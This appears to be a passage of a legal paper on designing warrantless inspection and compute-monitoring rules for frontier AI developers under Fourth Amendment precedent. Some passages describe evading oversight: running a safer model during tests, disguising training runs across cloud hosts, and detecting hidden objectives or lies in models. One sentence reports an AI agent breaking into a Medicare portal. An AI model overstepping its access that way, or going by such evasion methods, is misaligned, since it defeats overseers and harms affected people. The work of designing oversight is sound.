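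A developer challenging a warrantless inspection law would point to all of these measures. After *Patel*, a legislature that had never considered tamper-evident logs or preservation rules would struggle to convince a court that only surprise, warrantless visits would work.

The government's best reply is that a log contains only what the company puts into it. Scher concedes that records handed over on request are weaker evidence than an auditor inside the building. A developer could train a model on chips it never connected to the logging system, and the chain of codes would still look intact. Inspectors can compare the log with the cloud provider's bills and the models the company releases, but sometimes they will have to arrive unannounced and check that the log matches what is running. They could get an *ex parte* warrant for each visit and inspect each developer a few times a year.

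## Writing inspection rules that can stand in for a warrant

A legislature can choose the wording of its inspection clause, but not how dangerous frontier AI is or how long governments have regulated it. Whether the law meets the third *Burger* criterion, an adequate substitute for a warrant, depends largely on that wording. The Supreme Court applied this criterion loosely in *Burger* and strictly in *Patel*, so a sensible drafter would write the clause to meet the stricter standard.

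### What a warrant does for an owner

A warrant tells the owner that the search is lawful and how far it can go, and it keeps inspectors from setting those limits themselves. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an inspection statute must do both.

An owner has to know that inspectors will come from time to time and what they will check, so notice depends on the law's standards as much as on its inspection clause. Under the mine act, the government also had to notify operators of proposed standards. Justice Brennan pointed out in his *Burger* dissent that a complete list of possible violations also limits the search, because inspectors have no reason to look where they could not find one. A law that required AI developers to take "reasonable safety measures" would let inspectors look at almost anything, whereas under a law that required developers to record every download of a model's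 weights, inspectors would know to ask for the download record.

Limits on the inspectors must cover time, place and scope, a phrase the Court took from *Biswell*. The statute should fix when inspectors may come and how often, which businesses and rooms they may enter, and what they may examine. In *Dewey* the Court also warned against inspections "so random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that an owner does not really expect them. An AI developer should therefore know roughly how many visits to expect in a year, but not the dates.

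### New York's cannabis inspections

Two New York courts recently applied this criterion to the same law and reached opposite results. The state legalised recreational cannabis in 2021 and created the Office of Cannabis Management to license and inspect sellers. In 2024 the office's inspectors, accompanied by tax agents and police, searched several shops licensed to sell hemp, a form of cannabis that is generally too weak to intoxicate. At one Manhattan shop, 15 to 20 armed officers in bulletproof vests found a single clerk on duty. They searched the basement and locked cabinets, told the clerk to open a safe whose combination he did not know, and seized goods that the shop valued at $100,000. The shop said certificates showing the goods were legal stood directly behind them on the shelves, but the inspector did not examine the certificates.

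The shops sued. In *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd* (2025), the Supreme Court for Albany County, a trial court, granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Justice Thomas Marcelle had no doubt that cannabis was a closely regulated industry, and he assumed that warrantless inspections were necessary. But he found nothing in the statute that limited the inspections' timing or scope or the inspectors' discretion, and the office had cited no regulation that did. He allowed the office to inspect only the shops' retail space, with at most two inspectors, who had to be unarmed unless the office had documented a security concern.

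Business advocates welcomed the ruling. In *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, Woislaw (2025) called it a reminder that a regulated business keeps its right to be free of unreasonable searches. Five judges of the state's intermediate appeals court unanimously reversed the ruling 17 months later, on June 11, 2026, in a decision of the same name (Appellate Division, Third Department, 2026).

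The appeals court found the missing limits mainly by reading the office's regulations together with the statute. Applicants for a licence had to agree to inspections in advance. The regulations listed the products and records that inspectors could examine, identified the people they could interview, and included a warning that police might come too. The statute listed what inspectors could seize. Inspectors could not break into locked areas, and they needed probable cause to search beyond the listed places.

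The court also required the shops, in their facial challenge, to show that the law was invalid in every possible application. *Patel* had softened this rule by counting only the searches that depend on the challenged law, but the New York judges did not discuss this. They also refused to rule on how officers had behaved in particular shops, because the owners had not first gone through the office's own hearings.

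The decision helps a government that wants to inspect AI developers, but it would be a weak foundation for a new law. The judges identified no rule on how often the office could visit a shop or how it chose which shops to visit, and Los Angeles lost in *Patel* partly because it had no such rules. A federal court is not bound by the New York ruling and could easily strike down an inspection law for the same gap. The shops had also not relied on the state constitution, under which New York's highest court rejected the junkyard law.

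Three months earlier, the same appeals court had struck down a New York law because the inspections it exposed landlords to were too broad. The law barred landlords from refusing tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and landlords who accept the vouchers must give officials "full and free access" to their premises and records, according to Rosenberg & Estis (2026). The state argued that the law itself authorised no searches, but the court replied in effect that it forced landlords into a programme that did authorise them. The court found the permitted searches "exceedingly broad", as quoted by New York Appellate Digest (2026). The state's attorney general announced an appeal on April 2, according to Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026).

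The two decisions are consistent because the cannabis rules listed what inspectors could examine and the housing rules did not. Drafters of an AI law should therefore be wary of copying the nuclear industry's rule of "immediate unfettered access." A state also could not avoid the problem by ordering developers to join a private certification scheme that required them to admit officials.

### A weak clause

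The following clause is an invention, but most of its phrases have close counterparts in real laws.

> Any officer of the Department may enter the premises of any artificial intelligence developer at any reasonable time and without notice. The officer shall have full and free access to all systems, models and records, and may copy any material relevant to safety. A person who refuses commits a misdemeanour.

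A government lawyer could defend parts of this clause. The gun law upheld in *Biswell* allowed inspections "at all reasonable times", the junkyard law in *Burger* let any police officer inspect, and refusal was a misdemeanour under that law too. But the junkyard law limited officers to business hours and to records, vehicles and parts, while this clause lets them see everything. It also applies to every AI developer, including a two-person start-up, without explaining how officials choose which ones to inspect, which was the fault in the workplace law in *Barlow's*. Under *Patel*, the clause would almost certainly fail.

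### A strong clause

A second hypothetical clause, with specific numbers, assumes that Congress already requires a licence, with detailed safety standards, for any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the previous year and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

1. **Companies.** This section applies only to licence holders. The Office publishes a list of them each January.
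2. **Routine visits.** Inspectors visit every licence holder six times a year: once in each quarter, and twice more on dates drawn from the whole year.
3. **Dates.** Each December an administrative law judge draws the dates by lot and seals them. The judge gives the inspectors each date one working day ahead. Nobody may tell the company.
4. **Extra visits.** Inspectors may make up to four more visits a year to a company, either to check that it has corrected a violation or within ten days after it reports a serious incident. Any other visit requires a warrant.
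5. **Hours and people.** Up to four unarmed civilian inspectors may visit, between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, for no more than three days. On arrival they hand over a notice stating their authority, what they may examine and how to object.
6. **Items.** For licensed models, inspectors may examine safety settings and monitoring software, records of access to the weights, records of training runs and internal use, and the results of required safety tests. They may privately interview the staff responsible for these items.
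7. **Copying.** Inspectors may copy the listed records. They may not copy weights, training code or customers' conversations, and may test a model only on the company's own machines.
8. **Refusal.** If a company refuses, the inspectors do not force entry. The company must preserve every listed item from that moment, and a federal judge hears the dispute within two working days. A company that disobeys the judge's order owes up to $1 million a day.
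9. **Crime.** Inspectors may give prosecutors evidence of a crime that they find while examining the listed items. They may not search for such evidence.

### How the strong clause would fare in court

The clause requires inspectors to visit every company on the list, so they can't choose whom to search. The mine act likewise required inspection of every mine, which helped it survive in *Dewey*. A developer would have trouble arguing that officials had singled it out.

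Six routine visits a year are more than the four that the act required at most underground mines. With the extra visits, the maximum is ten a year. The Supreme Court has never required a maximum, but including one burdens the government little and answers Justice Scalia's objection in *Patel* about harassment.

**Dates.** If inspectors came once a quarter, a company visited in January could relax until April. The two floating visits prevent this. The chance that at least one of them falls in a given quarter is 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, so a company could not be sure that a visit was the quarter's last. Only after the sixth visit, which could not come before October, would it know that routine visits were over for the year. The closest precedent is the mine act's irregular schedule for mines with explosive gas. A licence holder would know that six visits were coming, which should meet the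 Court's concern in *Dewey* about owners who had no real expectation of inspection, even if a company objected that drawing lots makes the visits "random", the word used in that case.

The provision for extra visits is the clause's weakest part, because it gives officials some choice. The clause limits that choice by tying each extra visit to an event on record. The mine act went further and ordered an immediate inspection when a miner reported imminent danger. A legislature might want the same for an AI engineer's warning, but it would have to decide what counts as a warning. The raids on New York's hemp shops also began with complaints and tips, one of them from local police, that a shop was "possibly" selling illegal cannabis. Under the strong clause, inspectors who received a credible tip would take it to a judge, who could issue a warrant the same day.

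Limiting inspections to working hours follows *Burger*. Servers run all night, so a developer could schedule a forbidden training run for 2 a.m., but the run would leave records that inspectors could examine the next morning. The written notice serves one purpose of a warrant because staff at the door can read what the inspectors are allowed to do.

**Items.** The list resembles the one in New York's junkyard law, which covered the vehicles and parts that dealers had to record. It also keeps inspectors out of Google's email service and advertising business. AI companies change their tools constantly, so a statute that named particular software would soon be out of date. The Third Department's ruling supports leaving such detail to regulations. But regulations limit an agency less if the agency can rewrite them, so Congress should put the categories in the statute and let the regulations name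 the software. The power to inspect has to be in the statute in any case.

The stronger the inspection clause, the less a warrant seems to add. The Court reasoned this way in *Dewey*, where it relied on the mine act's detailed rules to uphold inspections without a warrant. But a developer could argue that a strong clause is also the kind of neutral plan on which a judge can issue a warrant. With ten licence holders, routine visits would require 60 warrants a year, each based on a draw that a judge had already supervised. The rules that meet the third *Burger* criterion would therefore weaken the government's argument on the second, necessity. They are still worth writing, because they would make warrants easy to get if a court demanded them.

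### After a refusal

The consequences for a company that refuses an inspection affect the law's chances in court more than any number in the clause. The options below are ordered from safest to riskiest.

| Consequence of refusing | Closest precedent | Effect on the law's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Court order, with a penalty for disobeying it | Mine act in *Dewey* | Best: a judge hears the company before it pays anything |
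| Fine after a hearing | New York's cannabis rules | Good, if the hearing officer is neutral |
| Immediate fine | $1,000 penalty against the quarry in *Dewey* | Depends on closely regulated status |
| Loss of licence | Pathogen laboratories | Similar, but a court may be stricter because the loss is so large |
| Arrest | Allowed in *Burger*, condemned in *Patel* | Poor: invalid if the industry is not closely regulated |
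| Forced entry | *Colonnade* | Worst: the Supreme Court has not upheld it under this exception |

The government can immediately fine a developer for refusing an inspection, or impose a lesser immediate penalty, only if courts accept that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry. Otherwise, under the U.S. Supreme Court's holding in *Patel*, a penalty for refusing is invalid unless the developer first has a chance to object.

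The strong clause delays any penalty until a judge has heard the company, so it has a good chance of surviving even if a court decides that frontier AI is not closely regulated. The judge's order would serve the purpose of a warrant if the judge checked that the visit followed the statutory plan. The Los Angeles city attorney, Mike Feuer, similarly called *Patel* a narrow ruling and said the city could write a new ordinance that complied with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

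In a footnote to the New York cannabis ruling, the Appellate Division, Third Department wrote that warrantless administrative searches are allowed as long as the owner has a chance for precompliance review. This conflates two rules. Inspectors can search a closely regulated business without offering that chance, but they must offer it to an ordinary business. The footnote does usefully distinguish a Los Angeles hotel operator, who could be arrested on the spot for refusing an inspection, from a cannabis seller, who gets a citation and then a hearing. The judges added that an Article 78 lawsuit might also provide enough review, as the trial court had held in Wheely's case. That is doubtful for a surprise visit, since a shop owner cannot file a lawsuit while inspectors wait. A law that schedules its own rapid hearing does not need to rely on Article 78.

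A hearing gives the company up to two working days to delete records. The duty to preserve evidence is meant to prevent this, and destroying records should carry the heaviest punishment. A company that refuses entry because it honestly thinks the inspectors have gone too far faces no penalty if it keeps its files intact, but wiping a server after refusing is a serious crime. This will not stop every company from cheating, but neither would an immediate fine for refusing entry, because a company with something to hide would pay it.

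The size of the penalty also matters, as the $500 fine in *Colonnade* showed. A fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, which would hurt a developer that spends $1 billion annually but barely affect Google. The court order helps when a fine is too small to deter a company, because a judge can hold executives in contempt after a hearing and jail them.

### Who inspects, and what happens when they find a crime

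*Burger* allows police officers to carry out administrative inspections, but an AI law should not use police for this. Brennan quoted a leading treatise on searches, which suggested that written limits on scope deserve more weight when specialised inspectors have to follow them, because specialists can be expected to understand the limits. He also cited a New York law on drug records, which had let any peace officer inspect until the legislature restricted inspections to health department staff. Marcelle wrote that cannabis inspectors, unlike sheriff's deputies, learn the difference between hemp and marijuana. Similarly, few police officers could tell whether a model's monitoring software was working.

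*Burger* lets inspectors use evidence of crime that they come across during an inspection. Suppose an inspector checking who has had access to a model's weights sees that an engineer copied them to a private account. The access record is on the statutory list, so the inspector can send it to prosecutors. Going on to read the engineer's email would be a criminal investigation and would need a warrant based on probable cause.

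The Supreme Court drew a similar line for fire investigators in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), which Brennan relied on. Officials may look for the cause of a fire under administrative rules. Once they have found it, they need a criminal warrant to search the rest of the house for evidence of arson. The *Burger* majority did not apply that reasoning to Burger's yard, so a looser clause might be upheld. But writing the line into the statute would give inspectors grounds to refuse if prosecutors asked them to help gather evidence.

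That sort of favour is the core of a pretext claim, in which a company argues that an inspection was really a police search. Courts usually ignore an officer's motives when they judge a search, but the actual purpose of an administrative search counts, a rule for which Marcelle cited federal appeals courts on both coasts. Armed tax agents had joined the raids, although they had no part in enforcing the licensing rules. Marcelle found that someone on the government's side had turned off the shops' security cameras. Officers had searched employees' lockers at one shop but did not scan the codes that would have shown whether products complied. He concluded that they were looking for contraband, and contrasted them with agriculture inspectors, who arrive with "clipboards, forms and pens".

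The appeals court looked mainly at the inspections' results. The state told the judges that the inspections had not led to any criminal convictions, and the shops could point to only one arrest, which prosecutors had dropped. That is weak evidence of purpose, because police can search for a crime and fail to find one. The judges relied on it because they were considering the law as written, and they left disputed facts, such as who had switched off the cameras, to the office's hearings. The shops' lawyer said the decision "gets the doctrine backwards" by giving the government a way around the Constitution in criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026). That overstates the ruling, which does not approve searches made for criminal enforcement, but it is a fair warning about how hard pretext is to prove before the facts come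 out.

In *Burger*, the majority rejected the pretext claim because the legislature's records showed a regulatory purpose and nobody disputed that the officers had acted under the inspection law alone. An AI inspection office would want to be able to show the same, and choosing inspection dates by lot makes that easier. If a judge drew the date of a March visit in December, the FBI cannot have prompted it. The risk of pretext is concentrated in visits added outside that schedule, which is a good reason not to let police tips trigger them.

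Congress could also create a pretext problem in the safety standards. Brennan noted that *Burger* did not decide whether a state could relabel an ordinary crime as a breach of regulations and search for it without probable cause. A licence condition that only barred developers from assisting computer hacking would come close to such relabelling. A condition requiring developers to test each model for hacking ability and keep the results would give inspectors a regulatory requirement to check.

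### Keeping the weights and secrets safe

A developer's best practical objection is that every inspector is a possible source of leaks. A government office that collected copies of the weights from ten rival companies would be a better target for a foreign spy than any one of the companies. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to work out some of its characteristics, extract parts of its training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers.

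The strong clause addresses the largest risk by keeping the model weights on site. Inspectors don't need a copy of the weights to check who has had access to them, whether the safety settings are on, or how the model answers a test. They can also read most documents on site, which Illinois already lets developers require of their auditors. This rule makes enforcement harder, because the office may need proof months later. The company could keep a sealed copy of anything disputed and give the inspectors only a short code calculated from it, which would reveal any later change to the copy, as in a tamper-evident log.

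If tests run on the company's own machines, a dishonest company could run a safer model than the one its staff use, or pass off a prepared answer as the model's. Swapped answers are hard to catch without looking inside the model, so an inspector limited to asking questions will miss things. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed.

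But inspectors can look inside a model without taking it away, and they may not need to see very much. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to spot lies by four openly available language models, and most of the improvement came from access to one hidden layer. Adding more layers helped little, and did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Those models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The result still suggests that Congress could allow inspectors to read a limited set of internal signals on site, without giving them access to the whole model.

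The software that reads those signals would be a security risk, since a lab would be running outside code beside its most valuable files. The office could let each company examine and install the software when it gets its licence, and have inspectors bring new test questions to each inspection. The company would then know how the software worked without knowing the questions in advance.

People are harder to secure than files. The law could require inspectors to hold a security clearance, as inspectors of some pathogen laboratories must, and bar them from working for an AI developer for two years after they leave the office. Interviews are worth keeping despite the risk that staff reveal too much. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined developer might block employees from contacting the authorities, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews to get around this. Protecting information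 can also go too far. The strong clause would at least let inspectors query the model involved in an incident, which the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not do.

These protections also improve the law's chances in court. The hearing in the strong clause would serve the same purpose as the one in the mine act, which let an owner ask a judge to protect trade secrets. A developer could ask the judge to rule on one file while giving the inspectors access to everything else on the list.

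## Data centres, cloud customers and continuous monitoring

An inspection clause is easiest to apply when the developer owns the building, the machines and the records in them. But frontier developers often lease their chips, and the data centre may belong to a cloud company that rents other machines in the same halls to banks, hospitals and shops. To examine a training run there, an inspector would have to enter the cloud company's building and look at the developer's work on equipment that may also hold another customer's files.

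A legislature could rely less on visits by requiring developers to log what their chips do, or by requiring the chips to report to the government continuously. Fishing boats, trucks and gun shops already operate under similar rules, and federal appeals courts have begun to decide when such monitoring is a search.

### The landlord and the other tenants

If frontier developers became closely regulated, only their own expectation of privacy would fall. Cloud companies and their customers are in other industries. The Fifth Circuit's *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the charter-boat ruling that the Tenth Circuit drew on in the kennel case, cited an earlier case in which the exception did not cover a man in a pickup truck, even though it might cover trucking companies. By the same reasoning, a company does not become a frontier developer by renting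 chips to one. Google both rents out chips and develops frontier models, and a court that followed the Fifth Circuit would probably consider the two businesses separately.

The host also has rights in its own billing and usage records, as the hotels in *Patel* had in their guest registers. Unless the cloud industry is closely regulated, an official needs a warrant, or a demand that the host can contest before complying, to get those records over the host's objection.

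Congress could regulate the hosts directly, and the government has tried something similar. An executive order of October 2023 told cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second over very fast connections, according to Ansari. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that a government can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to cheat. A duty to report is far from close regulation, so Congress would probably need to license large data centres and set detailed operating standards to bring the hosts within the exception.

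A data centre's other tenants have the strongest objection to inspections. A hospital that stores patient files in the cloud has not accepted AI inspections, and a developer using the same data centre cannot accept them on its behalf. Inspectors could largely avoid the problem by examining only the machines that a licensed developer leases. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to shared premises in *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), a case about day-care businesses in private homes. It struck down a law that let inspectors enter at any time, and said that they could search only the parts of the home that children used, and only while the children were there. But when a data centre lease ends, the host may wipe the machines and rent them to someone else, so the law would have to require someone to keep a record of what the developer did on them.

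### Ways to check compute, and how ready they are

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists those most useful to an inspector.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Which chips are in the building | Ready | Takes many staff and covers only the day of the visit |
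| Cloud billing records | Type of chip, hours used, power drawn | Ready | Each host sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises training | Which customers seem to be training models | Ready if everyone cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised runs |
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Near-term | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Location checks | Where a chip is | Near-term | Strong protection against tampering needs more research |
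| Meter built into the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Chip that certifies its own work | Which program ran | Needs research | Does not yet work across many chips |
| Training record that inspectors can replay | How a developer trained a model | Needs research | Methods are at an early stage |

To interpret a chip count, inspectors need to know how many chips there should be. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to its destruction, as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so the registry would have few factories to cover. Location checks measure how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies quickly to a server in Virginia cannot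 be in Asia. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Neither method shows what a chip is doing. Software can infer this from power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. A developer could still split a run among several cloud companies so that no single host saw a large job. Ansari reports a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an openly released language model, could have been hidden as 58 separate jobs. Catching this would require the hosts to share information about their customers.

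Hardware that reports its own use would reveal less about other cloud customers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has a secure area that can sign a statement about the software running on it. A regulator could use such statements to check that a developer had run a required safety test, without seeing the model. But current versions of this feature do not work for jobs spread over many chips, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. A developer could also save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that an inspector could repeat part of the run and check whether the results match. Scher concluded in June 2026 that verifying how chips are used still needs significant research, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could start quickly.

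The methods that are ready today therefore put officials inside buildings or give them records about a host's customers, and these are the most likely to raise Fourth Amendment problems. Ansari describes a proposal that would reduce the intrusion with existing technology. The host would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This method would not cover chips that a developer owns.

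### Keeping a record

Since January 2024 California has required licensed gun dealers to film their premises around the clock, with sound indoors. The cameras must cover the entrances, the displays and the sales counter. Dealers must keep the recordings for a year and certify annually that the system works. State inspectors may check the system itself, but otherwise officials generally need a warrant or other court order to obtain the footage.

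A group of dealers, customers and gun-rights organisations sued, arguing that a search began when the cameras started recording, whether or not any official ever watched. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument in *Richards v. Newsom*, decided on August 27, 2026. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, applied both tests for a search. The state had not intruded on the dealers' property, because the dealers bought and installed the cameras themselves. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), by contrast, police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car.

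The state had not invaded anyone's privacy either, because it had not obtained the footage. Koh relied on cases in which the government took location records from phone companies and from Google. In the latest, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court treated the search as occurring when police "acquire" the records. The plaintiffs had read these cases to mean that the collection itself was a search, but Koh said nothing in them supported this.

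She also rejected the argument that the law turned dealers into agents of the state. Filming one's own shop is not something only governments do, and many dealers had cameras before the law required them. The Supreme Court gave a similar answer in 1974, when banks objected to keeping records that federal rules required.

Judge Lee, dissenting in part, did not dispute this reasoning about recording but objected to the inspections. As he read the law, an official could enter a home-based dealer's house at 2 a.m. or on Christmas Day to check the equipment, then watch hours of footage on the pretext of seeing whether it worked. He thought *Rush* prohibited that. The majority replied that other statutes authorised the inspections, that the plaintiffs had not challenged those statutes, and that the law would meet the *Burger* criteria anyway because it limited who could inspect, where, and for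 what purpose.

The majority is right that the law allows access only to check compliance, but Lee makes a fair point that it doesn't limit how much footage an inspector may play. An AI law could avoid this dispute by letting inspectors test whether a log is complete and unaltered without reading its entries.

Lee also argued that recording every conversation in a gun shop would discourage customers from talking about politics, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority answered that the plaintiffs had only a general fear of misuse. Lee's argument would apply with at least as much force to a law that made AI developers store everything users typed. A log of training runs would contain no customer conversations.

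A court decision on federal trucking rules supports the same distinction between keeping a record and reading it. In 2012 Congress ordered most interstate trucks to carry a device, linked to the engine, that logs whether the engine is running, the time and the truck's approximate location, according to Justia's summary of *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). Drivers challenged the rule requiring the device, which replaced paper logs of their hours, but the Seventh Circuit upheld it. The judges did not need to decide whether requiring the device was a search, because the rule met the *Burger* criteria in a trade they had found to be closely regulated. In applying those criteria, though, they said that any search occurs when officers review the data, not while the driver collects and stores it.

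It helped the government that the trucking companies kept the data rather than the agency, that inspectors could look at the device but had no new power to search the truck, and that an official memorandum limited the data to enforcing the rules on hours. The device also kept the original entry even if someone later edited it, which mattered because drivers had said that companies pressed them to change their paper logs. The judges relied on the widespread falsification of logs to find the inspections necessary. A government that wanted automatic logs from AI developers would have a stronger case if it could show that developers' own reports had been wrong.

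### Sending the record to the government

Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that sends their boat's position to a database used by fisheries regulators. The tracker takes one reading a minute while the boat is moving and one every six hours at its mooring, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*. It stays on even when the owner takes the boat out for pleasure. The interstate commission behind the rule chose one reading a minute because a slower rate would not distinguish a boat hauling traps from one passing through. The state wants the data to estimate lobster stocks, protect endangered whales from fishing lines and find gear far offshore.

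Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that Maine's tracking rule imposed an unreasonable search. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), a unanimous First Circuit panel upheld the rule under the *Burger* criteria. But before the appeal, each side had conceded one of the hardest questions. Maine had accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen had accepted that lobstering is a closely regulated industry. Thompson tried to withdraw his side's concession on appeal, but the court refused, noting that it rejects such attempts "with near religious fervor". It therefore did not decide whether lobstering falls within the exception, and in a footnote it left open whether *Patel* had changed the test for that.

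The parties also agreed that Maine had a substantial interest in conserving lobsters, which left the second and third criteria. On necessity, Thompson argued that the state could manage with fewer readings, or could track boats only in federal waters. The judges replied that the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but the method it picks need only reasonably serve its purpose. Less frequent tracking would still be a warrantless search, only one "more suited to his preferences".

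This reading would help a government that wanted to monitor AI chips, because a developer could not defeat the rule just by proposing a less intrusive version. A developer could still argue that logs kept by the company, together with a warrant to read them, would serve the purpose just as well. That argument concerns whether the government needs to search without a warrant, which the First Circuit agreed is the right question. The judges had little reason to examine whether warrants would have worked, because Thompson did not argue that the state could have obtained them.

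The third criterion was harder to apply, because the tracker searches continuously and nobody visits the boat. The judges reasoned that a "mindless" device cannot harass anyone or decide whom to single out, so it removes the discretion that a warrant would limit. But they also found it difficult to describe a search that never stops as limited in time. They upheld the tracking because lobstermen may haul their traps at almost any hour, so a tracker that worked only during business hours would miss much of the fishing. They also stressed that it records only time and position. AI chips run all night too, which would help the government justify continuous monitoring. Whether that monitoring was similarly narrow would depend on what the chips reported.

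Thompson's final argument was that tracking on this scale is unreasonable even if it meets the *Burger* criteria. The court answered that the criteria are the test of reasonableness, and that judges do not weigh privacy a second time. If frontier AI became closely regulated, a developer in the First Circuit could not defeat monitoring that met the criteria by arguing that it was excessive.

On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). About 1,200 lobstermen will keep carrying the trackers. The Court did not decide whether the First Circuit was right. Maine had urged the justices to turn the case away because of the two concessions and because Thompson was raising a trespass argument he had not made in the appeals court. Either would have been a good reason to wait for a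 case without these problems.

The Fifth Circuit took a very different view of a milder rule in *Mexican Gulf Fishing*. A federal agency had ordered charter fishing and sightseeing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to report their position at least once an hour. The required tracking device cost about $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, for businesses that earned roughly $26,000 a year. Captains already had to report each trip and its catch to the agency, and the government's lawyer could not give the judges a single example of a false report when they asked for one.

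The court struck down the rule mainly because the fisheries statute did not authorise it and the agency had not answered Fourth Amendment objections. It did not decide whether the tracking was unconstitutional, though two of the three judges thought it very likely was. They concluded that charter boats are not closely regulated, because they catch about 0.2% of the fish taken in the Gulf each year and the government could show no history of searching them without warrants.

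The First Circuit and the Fifth Circuit did not formally disagree, because the First Circuit had to assume that the industry in its case was closely regulated and the Fifth Circuit found that the industry in its case was not. The decisions suggest that the status of the industry matters more than how often the device reports. Congress would also have to authorise AI monitoring explicitly, because the agency in *Mexican Gulf* lost after relying on a power to require "equipment" on boats. An AI office with only a general power to require safety measures could lose for the same reason.

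### A log and a live feed

Suppose one law required every frontier developer to record when each training run started and stopped, how many chips it used and how much computing it did. A second law required the developer to send the same figures to a government server every minute. Under the reasoning in *Richards*, the first law would involve no search until an official asked to see the log, but the second would involve one as soon as the data arrived.

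| What the law requires | When the search happens | What the government would need today |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps a log of training runs | When officials obtain the log | Nothing for the log itself; consent, legal process or a warrant to read it |
| Developer also sends a short code that would reveal changes to the log | Arguably never, since the code discloses no entries | Probably only a clear statute |
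| Chips send figures on their use to the government | As the data arrives | A chance to object first, or closely regulated status and a scheme that meets the *Burger* criteria |
| Developer sends training code, weights or conversations | As the data arrives | The same, with a much weaker case on necessity and scope |
| Host sends data on every customer | As the data arrives | Probably a chance for the host to object, and perhaps for the customers too |

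The logging law has strong legal support. It would not depend on the closely regulated industry exception, which is an important advantage while frontier AI remains outside that exception. *Richards* binds the federal trial courts in California, the leading developers' home state. The ruling does not depend on the history of gun regulation, because the government needs no exception when it has not conducted a search.

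However, the law should let developers choose and install their own equipment. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that the dealers had done this when it held that there was no search, and again when it rejected a claim that the state had taken their property without paying. The Supreme Court had found such a taking when New York made landlords let cable companies fix wires to their buildings. A law that sent officials into data centres to attach a government-built meter to each rack would invite claims that it authorised both a search and a taking.

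Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so a law requiring them to keep those records would resemble the bank rules. A law requiring them to examine what their customers run and report anything suspicious would be different. Unlike the gun dealers, who were filming their own shops, the cloud companies would be searching other people's work on government orders, much as the railways in *Skinner* tested their crews. A court could well treat them as the government's agents. Counting chip-hours is therefore legally safer than analysing customers' programs, though it would reveal less.

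The live feed would probably fail a court challenge today. Unless developers counted as closely regulated, the government would have to give each one a chance to object before the feed began. A single hearing at which a judge reviewed the list of figures and the rules for using them might be enough. The trial judge in Wheely's case accepted less than that for New York's monthly trip records, but her decision is on appeal. Warrants are also possible for continuous monitoring. Federal criminal rules already let a judge authorise a tracking device for up to 45 days and then extend the order. Similar terms for ten developers would mean about 80 orders a year.

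If Congress first made frontier AI a closely regulated industry, the government's best precedent would be *Thompson*, in which the First Circuit upheld location trackers on lobster boats. A feed that reported only how many chips were in use and how much computing they did would be about as narrow as a boat's position. It would apply equally to every licence holder, so officials could not choose whom to monitor. The law should also follow the truck rules and limit use of the data to enforcing the licence, because officials could otherwise decide how to use it. The comparison with *Thompson* would not hold for a feed of model weights or conversations, because the court relied on the tracker not recording everything that happened on board.

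A developer could again argue that warrantless monitoring is unnecessary because officials can read a tamper-evident log later with a warrant. The government would need to explain why it should have the figures immediately. Its best answer is that an unlicensed training run can finish before anyone reads the log, and a live feed would let officials stop it. That is a real benefit under a law that prohibits certain runs, but it adds little to a law that only requires developers to report them.

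A feed of chip use would also miss much of what worries regulators. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, a meter on the chips would probably have shown ordinary activity. To detect the break-in, officials would have needed records of what the agent did, which are far more sensitive and took OpenAI weeks to search. Congress could reasonably ask for a narrow feed to enforce training limits and leave the detailed records with the developer until an inspector has lawful access to them.
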